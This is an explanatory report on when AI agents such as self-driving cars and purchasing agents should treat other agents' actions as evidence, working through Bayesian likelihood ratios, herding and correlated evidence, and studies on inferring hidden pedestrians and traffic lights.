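# When an AI Agent Should Treat Other Agents' Behaviour as Evidence About the World

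## The question and the terms it needs

Social learning means updating beliefs based on what others do, how it turns out for them, or what they say. Psychologists were running experiments on it by the 1950s, and economists have modelled it formally with many participants since the early 1990s. It now matters to engineers too, because AI systems act alongside people and other AI systems. A system on a road, in a market or in a shared code base can learn from other agents, who may know things it does not, but who may also be guessing or copying each other.

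A self-driving car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road. Its sensors detect no problem in the lane, which is dry and empty as far ahead as they reach, but every other car has moved out of it. Should the self-driving car move over too?

The other drivers may have changed lanes because they can see, from higher seats, a mattress lying just past the bend. Perhaps only the first driver had a reason, or nobody did, and the rest followed her. They may all be using the same navigation app, which still shows a closure that the road crew lifted last night. Or they may all know the lane is fine but be heading to this evening's match, and the stadium exit is on the left.

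These cases look the same from inside the car but call for different responses. If the other drivers are avoiding a mattress, the car has reason to move too, but if they are going to a football match, a car headed elsewhere has no reason to follow. If they are copying the first driver, their behaviour is only as good a reason to move as whatever moved that driver. If they are acting on an outdated road closure, twenty drivers can be wrong as easily as one, because they all got the information from the same source.

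Another drawback of avoidance as evidence is that nobody finds out what is in the lane while everybody avoids it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the economic theory, gives two examples that don't involve traffic. Patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. Employers read a gap in a CV as a sign that other employers have already rejected the applicant.

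### The vocabulary

A private signal is information about the world that one agent has and others cannot see directly. The driver who has spotted the mattress has one, and so does a diner who got food poisoning at a restaurant last week. Social evidence is what an agent can learn about the world from the choices, movements or stated answers of others. A private signal becomes social evidence when the person who has it acts on it. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, gives the example that people who buy health insurance may reveal that they expect to be ill.

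However, Manski (2006) points out in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* that seeing somebody choose an option establishes only that they liked it at least as well as the other options open to them. An observer can tell that the drivers who moved left preferred the left, but can only guess at their reasons.

Social proof is the tendency to take the number of people or agents who chose something as a sign that it is right. For example, a tourist picks the fuller of two restaurants. Banerjee (1992) partly defends this habit in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. The diners already inside may have information that the tourist lacks, so it is rational to pay attention to their choice. But the number of diners can be larger than the number of judgments behind it. Sixty diners count as sixty judgments if each of them read the menu and looked through the window, but perhaps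 as only one if they arrived on the same coach and the tour guide chose the restaurant.

In this report, herding means making the same choice as others because one has seen them make it. A pedestrian who stops to stare at the sky because other people are staring at it is herding. A survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a 1969 experiment that drew crowds this way, using confederates who were looking at nothing. Economists use "herding" in several senses, and the survey's formal definition requires only that everyone behaves alike from some point on, whatever the reason. When herding leads each newcomer to copy others regardless of its own signal, economists call it an information cascade.

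*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons people follow others. Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say or do as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person goes along to meet others' expectations and fit in. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* gives examples of both. Travellers who follow the crowd off the plane to find the baggage carousel are under informational influence, and they come to believe that the carousel is that way. People who buy shoes they cannot afford so that a group they care about will accept them are under normative influence, and they may have no new belief about the shoes.

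Normative and informational influence usually occur together, and separating them takes a somewhat artificial setup. Deutsch and Gerard asked students at New York University to match the length of a line with one of three others. The task was easy, but on two thirds of the trials three confederates posing as fellow students all gave the same wrong answer. The study measured conformity, meaning how often students gave up an answer they would have given alone after seeing that others answered differently. Over two series of 18 trials, students who sat face to face with the confederates went along with an average of 7.08 wrong answers. The average was 5.92 for students who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel.

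The experimenters then kept the partitions and promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest mistakes. Errors rose from 5.92 to 12.47, even though the prize was for accuracy. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the rise to normative influence. The questionnaires support this, since seven of the fifteen students in the prize condition wrote of an obligation to the group and none in the comparison condition did. But the prize may also have increased informational influence, because it gave each student some reason to think that the others were looking carefully. The 5.92 errors without the prize may not reflect informational influence alone either, because many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous.

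### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Its handiest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule then needs one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a medical test, it is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003). Other drivers can serve as a test for a blocked lane in the same sense, and the result is positive when they stay out of that lane.

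An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Before the car considers the traffic, it puts the chance of an obstacle at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that all the other drivers leave the lane 90% of the time when something blocks it, and 10% of the time when nothing does. The likelihood ratio is then 9. If the car sees them all leave, it multiplies the prior odds of 1/9 by 9, which gives even odds, or a 50% chance of an obstacle.

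On the evening of a match, drivers may leave a clear lane empty 45% of the time. The car has seen the same thing in both cases, but here the likelihood ratio falls to 2, so the odds of an obstacle are 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

How strongly an avoided lane suggests a blockage depends on both how likely drivers would be to avoid a blocked lane and how often they would avoid a clear one. It is easy to consider only the first, which is nearly certain and is very little evidence by itself. The copying, the stale closure and the stadium exit all affect the second, because each can empty a lane that has nothing wrong with it.

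The car may multiply in a new ratio for each additional driver only if the drivers' choices are independent of one another given the state of the lane. Copying breaks that condition, and so do correlated errors, which are mistakes that two agents make on the same cases more often than independent agents would.

### What an LLM agent sees of others

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that is also used to choose actions. Software gives the model a task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model writes its next step, such as running a command, sending a message or placing an order. The software carries out the step, adds the result to the record and gives the model the task and updated record again. Several agents may run the same underlying model with different instructions. As sources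 of evidence, these agents are copies of one another, even if their prompts give them different roles.

An LLM agent can observe others' behaviour in a few ways. Its prompt, the text the model reads before responding, may contain other agents' answers. A shop or a software library may show it counts and ratings. It can find files, comments and logs that others left in a shared workspace. If the model steers a vehicle or a robot, cameras and other sensors detect the movements of whoever is nearby.

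These forms leave out different information. An answer in a prompt may include reasons, which the agent can check. A download count includes neither reasons nor the order of events, so forty separate judgments look the same as one judgment and thirty-nine imitations of it. A log usually preserves the order. A movement has order and timing but no words, so the agent has to infer what the mover wanted.

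An AI agent can face a situation like the lane example when it chooses software. It needs a package to read spreadsheets and finds one that fits, then notices that no other agent on the project has ever used it. The others may have hit a bug. The first of them may have picked a different package, and the rest reused its code. They may all be copies with the same habitual choice, or their tasks may have needed a feature that this package lacks.

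### Learning, imitation and common cause

Three processes can lead agents to do the same thing. In learning, an agent changes its beliefs about the world after seeing what others do, and acts on the new belief. For example, it sees others leave a lane, concludes that the lane is probably blocked, and moves too. In imitation for its own sake, an agent copies others regardless of what it believes about the lane, whether from habit, to fit in, or because matching them benefits it. With a common cause, each agent responds separately to the same thing and would have done so alone, as when everyone on a street puts up an umbrella because it has started to rain.

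The first two fit into Manski's scheme, which sorts social interactions by what one agent's action changes for another. An action can change another agent's expectations, which is learning, or its preferences, as in conformism or jealousy. His example of drivers in a country with no traffic laws also belongs under preferences, because each driver wants to keep to the side the others use, though no one has discovered anything about that side of the road. An action can also change constraints by altering what is available. In the opening scene, this last effect is a reason not to follow the others, since the lane they avoid is faster if it is clear.

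The three differ in what happens if the followers find out that the leaders were only guessing. Followers who were learning from the leaders lose their reason to follow, while those who were imitating for its own sake carry on. Those who were responding to a common cause also carry on, because their behaviour never depended on the leaders.

Without such an intervention, the processes are very hard to tell apart. Manski compares the difficulty to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. The image might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the image's, or something else might cause both. Watching for longer does not help the observer tell which is true, because that requires some knowledge of optics and of people.

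Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, consider a parent's old question: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? They give six reasons why a boy named Ian might answer yes. Joey's example might inspire him, or Joey might infect him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. The two might be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, because they met in a club for thrill-seekers, or because they share a love of roller-coasters, which comes from the same hidden appetite for thrills that leads them to jump. Or both might be standing on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 as it collapses, when jumping is safer than staying.

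The hidden appetite for thrills is the difficult case. Whether Joey jumped yesterday is evidence about his appetite. Friends tend to be alike, so Joey's appetite is evidence about Ian's, which predicts whether Ian jumps today. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him, and knowing who jumped first doesn't settle whether he does. Observers can test for influence by measuring the hidden trait, making strong assumptions, or running an experiment in which they hold Joey back and see whether Ian still jumps.

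Researchers who study financial markets have had the same problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised earlier empirical work for treating clustered trades as herding, when the traders could have been reacting to the same public announcement.

Shalizi and Thomas write for a researcher who wants to know whether Joey influenced Ian. An agent standing on the bridge wants to know what Joey's jump reveals about the bridge, and this question sorts the cases differently. At Tacoma Narrows, neither boy influences the other, but Joey's jump is excellent evidence about the bridge because the bridge's state caused both jumps. If a shared taste for thrills caused them instead, Joey's jump reveals nothing about the bridge. In the road example, the mattress, the stale closure and the football match are all common causes, but only the mattress is in the lane. A common cause is therefore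 not enough reason to discount agreement.

An agent in the situation has some advantages over the researcher. It can sometimes ask the others why they moved, slow down and look, or find out how they were built. But its conclusions still depend on its assumptions as well as its data, as Manski notes is true of ordinary people and social scientists alike. The car would learn much more from finding out that there is a match this evening than from watching another fifty cars leave the lane, which would add little because all fifty fit every one of the explanations.

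## What one observed action is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio in the lane example came from invented figures for how often drivers leave a blocked lane and how often they leave a clear one. Both figures depend on what the drivers know and what else might make them change lanes. A model with three numbers shows how these factors affect the figures.

Suppose a company's AI agent is buying parts and thinks a supplier has a 10% chance of being bad. It then sees another company's purchasing agent decline that supplier. The other agent has investigated the supplier with probability k. If it has, it judges correctly with probability r, so it declines a bad supplier with probability r and a good one with probability 1 − r. If it hasn't, it declines with probability b, the base rate, regardless of the supplier's quality, for example because its budget has run out or it already has a favourite.

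The other agent can therefore come to decline a bad supplier in two ways. It may look and judge correctly, which has probability kr, or not look and decline anyway, which has probability (1 − k)b. For a good supplier, the agent has to look and judge wrongly, with probability k(1 − r), or again decline without looking. Dividing one total by the other gives:

likelihood ratio = (kr + (1 − k)b) / (k(1 − r) + (1 − k)b)

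Let r be 0.9, b be 0.3 and k be 0.5. The other agent then declines 60% of bad suppliers (0.45 + 0.15) and 20% of good ones (0.05 + 0.15), so the ratio is 3. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, and the belief that the supplier is bad rises from 10% to 25%. If k is only 0.1, the agent declines 36% of bad suppliers and 28% of good ones, so the ratio is about 1.3 and the belief rises only to 12.5%.

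The term (1 − k)b is in both the numerator and the denominator, and it pulls the ratio towards 1. Without it the ratio would be r/(1 − r), or 9, the same as for an agent that has certainly checked. If agents that have not checked never decline, b is 0 and the ratio is 9 even when k is 0.1, because only an agent that has checked would decline. An unusual action can therefore be strong evidence even from a mostly careless agent. When k is 0.5 and b is 0.9, the ratio is 1.8, so a common action is weak evidence even from a fairly careful agent.

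Even when a decline raises the belief that a supplier is bad to 25%, the other agent probably never checked that supplier. Out of 1,000 suppliers, 100 of them bad, it declines 240. It checked 90 of those, half of which are bad, and declined the other 150 without checking. The decline is still some evidence that the supplier is bad, but it doesn't mean the other agent must know something about it.

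### When an action is informative

An action is informative about a fact if the actor had access to the fact, was competent to judge it, would have acted differently had the fact been different, and has goals the observer can take into account. The table shows how the purchasing example changes when one of these conditions weakens.

| The other agent | Declines a bad supplier | Declines a good supplier | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a decline |
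|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks half the time and judges well | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Checks a tenth of the time | 36% | 28% | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Checks half the time but is right only 60% of the time | 45% | 35% | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Has an even chance of being unable to buy at all | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Is looking for bad suppliers | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 3.6% |

The value of k depends partly on what the other agent can access. Even a diligent agent cannot check accounts that the supplier keeps private. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that infers what characters in stories believe, applies this condition strictly by prompting a language model not to assume that a character noticed a change unless the story clearly says so. A purchasing agent has no such text to rely on, so it has to estimate k from what it knows of the other agent's job and tools.

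Poor judgement weakens the evidence just as poor access does. An agent that checks half the time and is right 60% of the time provides exactly as much evidence as one that checks a tenth of the time and is right 90% of the time. At r = 0.5, checking is no better than tossing a coin, and the ratio is 1. Below that, the ratio is less than 1, and an agent's decision to decline is weak evidence in favour of what it declined.

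An agent may also know the truth and be unable to act on it. If company policy forbids it to buy abroad, it declines every foreign supplier, good or bad, so its refusal is not evidence about the supplier's quality. In *Agent-Aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles*, Parr, Khatri and colleagues (2021) infer the colour of a hidden traffic light from other cars' movements. They leave out obstructed cars for the same reason, because a car with a pedestrian in front of it stands still on green as well as on red.

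Opposed goals turn the evidence round. Suppose the other agent works for an investor who buys up failing suppliers cheaply, so that it declines the good ones. The two probabilities change places, the ratio becomes one third, and a decline lowers the belief from 10% to under 4%. If the observer thinks this agent is equally likely to want good suppliers or bad ones, the ratio is exactly 1, although the decline would be informative if the observer knew either goal for certain. (An actor with opposed goals may also stage its behaviour for whoever is watching.)

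Four-year-olds can learn from a liar by inferring the opposite of what he indicates. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber in which someone looked under two cups to see which one hid a sweet. A puppet warned the child that this person was a "big liar", and the person then pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds tended to pick the other one. With two cups, a liar who knows where the sweet is reveals its location as surely as an honest helper does, but with ten cups he would rule out only one.

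Shafto and colleagues model such cases with an informant who either knows the answer or guesses, and who either helps or hinders. The child in the model infers the informant's knowledge and intent together with the answer. In the version that best fitted four-year-olds' choices in four experiments, the child starts with a moderate expectation that people are knowledgeable and helpful. In later work over a wider age range, Eaves found that children's reasoning about intent develops clearly, but their reasoning about knowledge hardly changes.

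### Inferring what the actor knows and wants

An observer rarely has ready figures for a stranger's k, r and b. One way to get them is to ask which beliefs and goals would have made the observed action a sensible one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this into a calculation. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to go back from the actions to the goal:

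P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The model calculates the probability of the actions by assuming that agents take efficient routes to their goals, with some random deviation.

The options an actor passes up are also evidence. In one of the experiments, sixteen people watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Some mazes had a gap in the wall that made a short cut to goal B. When the alien walked round the wall instead of going through the gap, people judged B less likely to be its goal, and the model also gave B a lower probability. In the purchasing example, if the supplier is the cheapest and nearest, an agent that has not looked into it will seldom decline it. Lowering b, the chance that such an agent declines, from 0.3 to 0.05 while keeping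 k at 0.5 raises the ratio from 3 to 6.3 and the final belief from 25% to 41%.

The 2009 model infers only goals. It assumes the alien can see the whole maze, so the alien is never wrong and never knows anything the observer doesn't. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that drops this assumption and infers beliefs and goals together. In the main example, a student leaves his office for lunch and walks past a Korean food truck to look at a parking spot behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it never appears in the scene.

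A second experiment comes closer to the purchasing agent's problem. The researchers hid the positions of three food carts and asked participants to work them out from the path of a walker who could see them. They told participants which carts the walker liked best, and that either of his two favourites might be closed. On one path, the walker saw what stood at the north spot, went on until he could see the west spot, and then returned north. Participants inferred that his second choice was in the north and that his first choice was in the west but closed. Over 19 such paths, their average answers correlated at 0.91 with the model's. The correlation was 0.63 for a version of the model in which the walker always knew where everything was.

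These participants, though, had the advantage of knowing what the walker liked. In the experiment where people had to infer the student's tastes, they could see the trucks. An agent watching a market often knows neither what the other agent wants nor the fact it is trying to learn, and has to infer both from one action.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out how to do the calculation. The observer lists every combination of goal and state of the world, gives each one a prior probability, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed action under that combination. Suppose the other purchasing agent has definitely checked the supplier, but there is a 50% chance that it needs a part the supplier doesn't make. If it needs the same part as the observer, it declines a bad supplier 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If it needs a different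 part, it declines 90% of the time either way. After one decline, the probability that it needs a different part rises from 50% to 83%, while the probability that the supplier is bad rises only from 10% to 17%. The second increase is small because the agent was already quite likely to need a different part, which would explain the decline regardless of the supplier's quality.

A second decline would hardly help, but seeing the other agent order the same part from a more expensive supplier would. If that order rules out different needs as the explanation, the probability that the first supplier is bad rises to 50%. Similarly, people in the 2009 maze studies became more confident that an alien meant to visit a particular spot when it detoured through that spot from several starting points.

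Even knowing what a person would do in every situation is not enough to infer their goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this behaviour is compatible with any goals at all, given a suitable account of how the person turns goals into actions. An agent that wants good suppliers and chooses well behaves exactly like one that wants bad suppliers and chooses as badly as it can. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle the matter, since both are about equally simple. The observer has to assume something about how sensible the agent is, and cannot get that assumption from the behaviour.

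This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what people value, but a smaller one for an agent that only wants to know about the supplier. Reversing either the other agent's goals or its competence turns a ratio of 3 into one third, and reversing both brings it back to 3. The two explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann show to be indistinguishable therefore have the same implications for the supplier. An observer with a record of past declines and how those suppliers turned out can estimate the two probabilities directly, without inferring motives. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) treats drivers this way, learning from data how likely each manoeuvre is when a pedestrian is or isn't there. However, the record goes out of date when circumstances change. If a new budget rule makes the other agent decline twice as many suppliers, an observer that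 understands budgets can correct for it at once, but one that has only the record will keep overrating each decline as evidence.

### Inaction and selection

An action that does not happen can also be informative. In the food-truck example, Baker and colleagues point out that if the student walks round the building and does not come back, an observer who cannot see the far side can still infer that a truck is parked there and that he prefers it to the Korean one. The observer can infer this because the student would have come back if he had found nothing.

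Inaction is weaker evidence when the observer cannot tell whether the actor ever faced the choice. Suppose the purchasing agent sees only that the other agent has never ordered from the supplier. If there is just a 20% chance that the other agent ever considered it, the missing order has probability 0.92 for a bad supplier (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) and 0.84 for a good one (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The ratio is 1.1, so the belief that the supplier is bad rises from 10% to 11%. The same applies to the software package that no other agent on the project has used. Most packages go unused because nobody came across them.

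The opposite mistake is to overrate an action that the observer was almost certain to see. In the first version of the example, with k at 0.5, an observed purchase has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the belief that the supplier is bad from 10% to about 5%. That holds if the observer chose one agent and watched it. Now suppose that ten agents have independently considered the supplier, and the observer learns only whether any of them bought. At least one of the ten will buy from a bad supplier more than 99% of the time, so learning that someone bought is almost no evidence about the supplier. The likelihood ratio must account for how the observer learned of the action.

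People are poor at this even when they have all the information they need. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) ran an investment game in which a project succeeded if three hidden scores, each from 1 to 10, added up to at least 22. Each investor saw one of the scores and the results of only those earlier projects that someone had chosen to fund. Participants were told all this but still relied heavily on the past results and invested too optimistically.

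Suppose that projects with a visible score of 5 succeed 10% of the time, and that earlier investors each saw a different score and funded only projects where theirs was 8 or more. Funded projects with a visible score of 5 succeed 30% of the time, because those investors have already screened them on another score. An investor who takes that 30% as the chance of success for a new, unscreened project with a visible score of 5 overestimates it by a factor of three.

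Two of the findings follow from this. When Barron and colleagues replaced one player in three with a computer that made no such error, the naive players became more overoptimistic, because better choices made the record they saw look more favourable. The bias disappeared when investors could recognise the features that had led earlier ones to invest, because they could then compare similar investments. In a second experiment, a simpler set-up reduced the error, but much of it remained. An agent that reads reviews from a supplier's current customers has the same problem, because customers who had bad experiences may have left.

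### Facts and customs

The purchasing agent might instead want to know what its own company allows. If none of its colleagues buy from this supplier, there may be a rule against it. Behaviour is evidence about rules in much the same way as it is about facts, but it can also create a custom, whereas declining orders can't make a supplier's parts faulty. If everybody in an office comes to treat a supplier as off limits, then it is off limits in that office. Because a custom consists largely of what people do, people who follow it are evidence of it even if they don't know why it exists.

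Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn rules by watching other agents. Their small world had apples to eat, a river that needed cleaning and marked territories. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as leaving the apples in other agents' territory alone. A newcomer started with 68 candidate rules and judged each by how probable the others' actions would be if that rule were in force. The informative evidence came from gains that the others passed up. A hungry agent has no reason of its own to walk past a ripe apple, so when it does, a rule against picking that apple becomes more likely.

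After 300 steps the newcomer had learned 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it had become confident of were real. Some of the extra rules were near-duplicates, such as the same rule with a different threshold for how dirty the river was. Others came from assuming that an action was forbidden because nobody had been seen doing it. For example, newcomers concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty, when in fact the other agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty. Newcomers also missed real rules that agents often failed to follow. One rule required farmers to give apples to the agents who cleaned for them. Farmers had to chase those agents to do this and often failed, so newcomers tended to conclude that there was no such rule.

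Even a correctly learned rule may not be worth having. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compared the rules' effects, the duty to clean the river clearly improved the environment and let more apples grow, while bans on picking apples in sparse patches made little difference. The newcomer learned rules by the same method whether or not they did any good. In another experiment, three learners began with no rules at all. Each assumed that the others knew the rules and were following them, but all three were trying out guesses. They still converged on a shared set of rules, so their belief that the rules existed became true because they had acted on it. Many of these rules served no purpose.

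A company-wide habit of avoiding a supplier gives the purchasing agent good reason to ask someone before ordering, but weaker reason to think the parts are bad. The habit may have started with a batch of faulty parts, but it may equally have started with an unpaid invoice or a lawsuit that ended years ago, and the people who follow it may not know which.

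## How self-driving cars read the road from other drivers

A self-driving car's software predicts where nearby vehicles will go so that it can avoid them. Some researchers have used the same observations to infer what the other drivers have seen. The prediction and the inference can support opposite decisions. If a car in the next lane brakes, the software predicts that it will drop back, which makes it easier to overtake. But the car may be braking because someone is crossing in front of it, which is a reason not to overtake.

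Suppose the car in the next lane blocks the self-driving car's view of a crossing, and there is a 2% chance of a pedestrian there. The other driver brakes with probability 0.9 if there is a pedestrian and 0.05 if there isn't. If the driver brakes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18. The prior odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49, and the probability of a pedestrian rises from 2% to about 27%. That is ample reason to slow down, even though there is probably nobody there. If the driver doesn't brake, the ratio is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

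Now a second car brakes behind the first. Multiplying the odds by 18 again would give 324 to 49, or 87%. But the ratio of 18 belongs to a driver who can see the crossing. The second driver sees mainly the first car's brake lights, and when they come on she brakes, say, 95% of the time, whatever caused them. The ratio for both cars together is therefore:

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95) = 18

The second car adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 27%. Multiplying by 18 again would be right if the second car were in a third lane and its driver had her own view of the crossing and ignored the first car. If that driver kept going instead of braking, the probability would fall from 27% to under 4%. The software must therefore account for what each driver could see, as well as how many of them braked.

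### Inferring what is in the hidden space

The phrase "people as sensors" comes from Afolabi and colleagues. Their system uses an occupancy grid, a map that divides the road into small squares and gives the probability that each one is occupied. An ordinary grid has no information about squares hidden from the car's sensors. Their system estimates the probabilities for those squares from the behaviour of the nearest driver ahead.

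The inputs are that driver's distance from the crossing and ten readings each of speed and acceleration over the last half second. A clustering algorithm sorts these records into ten typical manoeuvres. For each square, the researchers estimate how often drivers make each manoeuvre when the square is occupied and when it is empty. These two frequencies correspond to the 0.9 and the 0.05 in the example, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the square is occupied.

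Five people in a driving simulator drove towards a crossing 1,440 times between them, and on half of the approaches a pedestrian appeared from behind an obstacle. The researchers scored each map by how far it was from the true one, so lower scores are better. Their method averaged 0.169, against 1.085 for a grid that ignored the driver. By the end of an approach, the two were much closer, at 0.289 and 0.377. The test conditions favoured the method, though, because the researchers had asked the participants to hold a steady speed. Drivers had few other reasons to brake, so one who braked had very likely seen a pedestrian.

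Results from real traffic were more mixed. Afolabi and colleagues used 346 video clips of drivers and pedestrians near crossings, with labels for what the car was doing but not its exact speed. They tried to infer where a hidden pedestrian was, initially assuming that every hidden position was equally likely.

| What the observed car was doing | Probability given to the pedestrian's true position |
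|---|---|
| Not taken into account | 0.064 |
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

Seeing a stopped car made the model's probability for the pedestrian's true position four times as high, but seeing a car slow down raised it by only a quarter. When the car was moving steadily, the method did worse than it would have by ignoring the car. Every test case contained a pedestrian, and the model treated a fast-moving car as a sign that the pedestrian was somewhere else. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this to missing context and too few examples of steadily moving cars.

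Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, put the inference inside the software that plans the car's movements, so that it changes how the car drives. Like inverse planning, their method assumes that drivers choose sensible actions most of the time. It gives each action a penalty, and an action becomes exponentially less probable as its penalty rises. The researchers learn the penalties from examples of people driving. Driving straight at a pedestrian has a very high penalty, so a driver who holds her speed probably doesn't see one.

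The planner weighs each possible state of the road by its current probability and works out the best sequence of moves for the next short stretch. It carries out the first move, updates the probabilities and plans again. In the simulated test, a human-driven car beside the self-driving car blocked its view of a crossing. When a pedestrian was there, the human driver slowed, the estimated probability of a pedestrian rose quickly, and the self-driving car prepared to stop before its sensors could detect the pedestrian. A more aggressive planner, which treated the hidden space as empty, braked hard when the pedestrian came into view and still failed to give way. When nobody was crossing, a cautious planner slowed down, but the new planner kept its speed because the human driver had not slowed.

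Sun and colleagues tested only this scene, and only in simulation. Their planner also ignores any possibility less likely than a set threshold, along with its safety constraints. In the braking example, one driver who fails to brake lowers the car's estimate of the chance of a pedestrian from 2% to 0.2%. With a threshold of 1%, the car would then stop planning for a pedestrian, even though that driver may not have been looking.

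The method can also learn about local driving, such as how fast traffic is moving. It does this by multiplying the probabilities of all the drivers' actions, without modelling how the drivers affect one another, so it would count ten cars stuck behind a slow lorry as ten drivers who had each chosen that speed.

### Several drivers at once

A driver moving at a steady speed may have an empty road ahead or may be keeping pace with other traffic. Averaging the two possibilities gives a half-occupied road, which is wrong in both cases. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, trained a neural network to keep the possibilities separate. It takes one second of a driver's position, heading, speed and acceleration and produces 100 candidate maps of the area ahead of that driver, each with a probability. In one of their examples,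 the two most likely maps for a driver who is slowing down both show something ahead. For a driver at a steady speed, one shows traffic and the other shows an open road, with similar probabilities.

Itkina and colleagues then combine the maps from all the visible drivers using Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Each driver's map contributes some weight to "occupied", some to "free" and a fixed 5% to "unknown". They use the result only for squares that the car's own sensors cannot see.

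Itkina and colleagues trained and tested the system on overhead recordings of a busy junction without traffic lights. It classified 72.2% of hidden squares correctly, compared with 68.2% for the method of Afolabi and colleagues, which they had extended to handle several drivers. But on occupied squares, the older method was right 83.4% of the time and the new one only 66.0%. Because most hidden squares are free, this loss barely affects the overall figure. Itkina and colleagues point out that the older method tended to call squares occupied. The new system reproduced the overall layout of the hidden area better, but for a car about to pull out, missing a vehicle is usually a worse mistake than suspecting one that isn't there.

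In one of their scenes, four drivers have stopped for a passing car that the self-driving car cannot see. The system combines the evidence from all four and correctly concludes that the hidden area is occupied. However, its rule assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose the four maps, one from each driver, each give the same square a 70% chance of being occupied. The rule turns this into about 95%, which is reasonable if all four drivers saw the passing car. If three of them stopped only because the first one did, the answer should stay near 70%. This is the same mistake as multiplying by 18 again for the second car in the queue, and it is easy to miss in a test where the conclusion happens to be right.

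### Inferring a traffic light

Other drivers can also reveal the colour of a traffic light that a self-driving car can't see. It helps here that they are all responding to the same thing, because that thing is the colour of the light. Parr and colleagues infer the colour from the position and speed of each car at the junction. The self-driving car measures these with lidar, a sensor that finds distances with laser light and still works when glare hides the traffic light from a camera.

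Their model contains an estimate of the lights in both directions and a rough account of how drivers behave at each colour, in which they are somewhat erratic but mostly obey the law. At each moment, the model combines what the camera sees of the light, if anything, with how probable the cars' movements would be under each colour. If cross traffic sets off, the model lowers the probability that the light facing the self-driving car is green.

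Parr and colleagues tested this on 21 difficult scenes from a public set of recordings made by a self-driving car, blanking out the camera's view of the traffic light for different lengths of time. They compared their model with a standard method that smooths the camera's readings over time and ignores other traffic. With the light visible throughout, their model was right 90.2% of the time and the standard method 88.1%. With the light hidden for the first 80% of each scene, the figures were 75.4% and 40.5%. With the light hidden throughout, their model was right 74% of the time, while the standard method always output "red". When the missing readings were scattered at random, using other drivers' behaviour made little difference, and the standard method was slightly ahead at the highest rate of missing readings short of a complete blackout.

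An estimate that is right 74% of the time is useful if the alternative is no information, but it isn't accurate enough to justify driving into a junction. The estimate also lags behind the light because it depends on human reactions. In one scene with glare, the light turned green after two seconds and the first driver reacted after four. This delay matters little when the light turns green, but when it turns red, the estimate may stay on green until other drivers begin to stop or the cross traffic sets off.

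The researchers leave out obstructed cars. This discards some evidence, but it also avoids one form of double counting, because a long queue counts for no more as evidence than the driver at the front.

A simpler version of the idea is already used to label data. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a collection of 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore for training and testing planning software. Its traffic-light labels are inferred from how the recorded traffic moved. A light is labelled green if vehicles crossed the junction in the direction it controls, and red if vehicles slowed down or stood in the approach lane. The labels cover only lanes with traffic to observe.

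This task is easier than the one Parr and colleagues set themselves, because the labelling happens after the drive and no car has to act on a guess. Errors can still matter later, because this rule treats a driver who runs a red light as evidence that the light was green, and a planner trained on the labels would learn from the wrong label.

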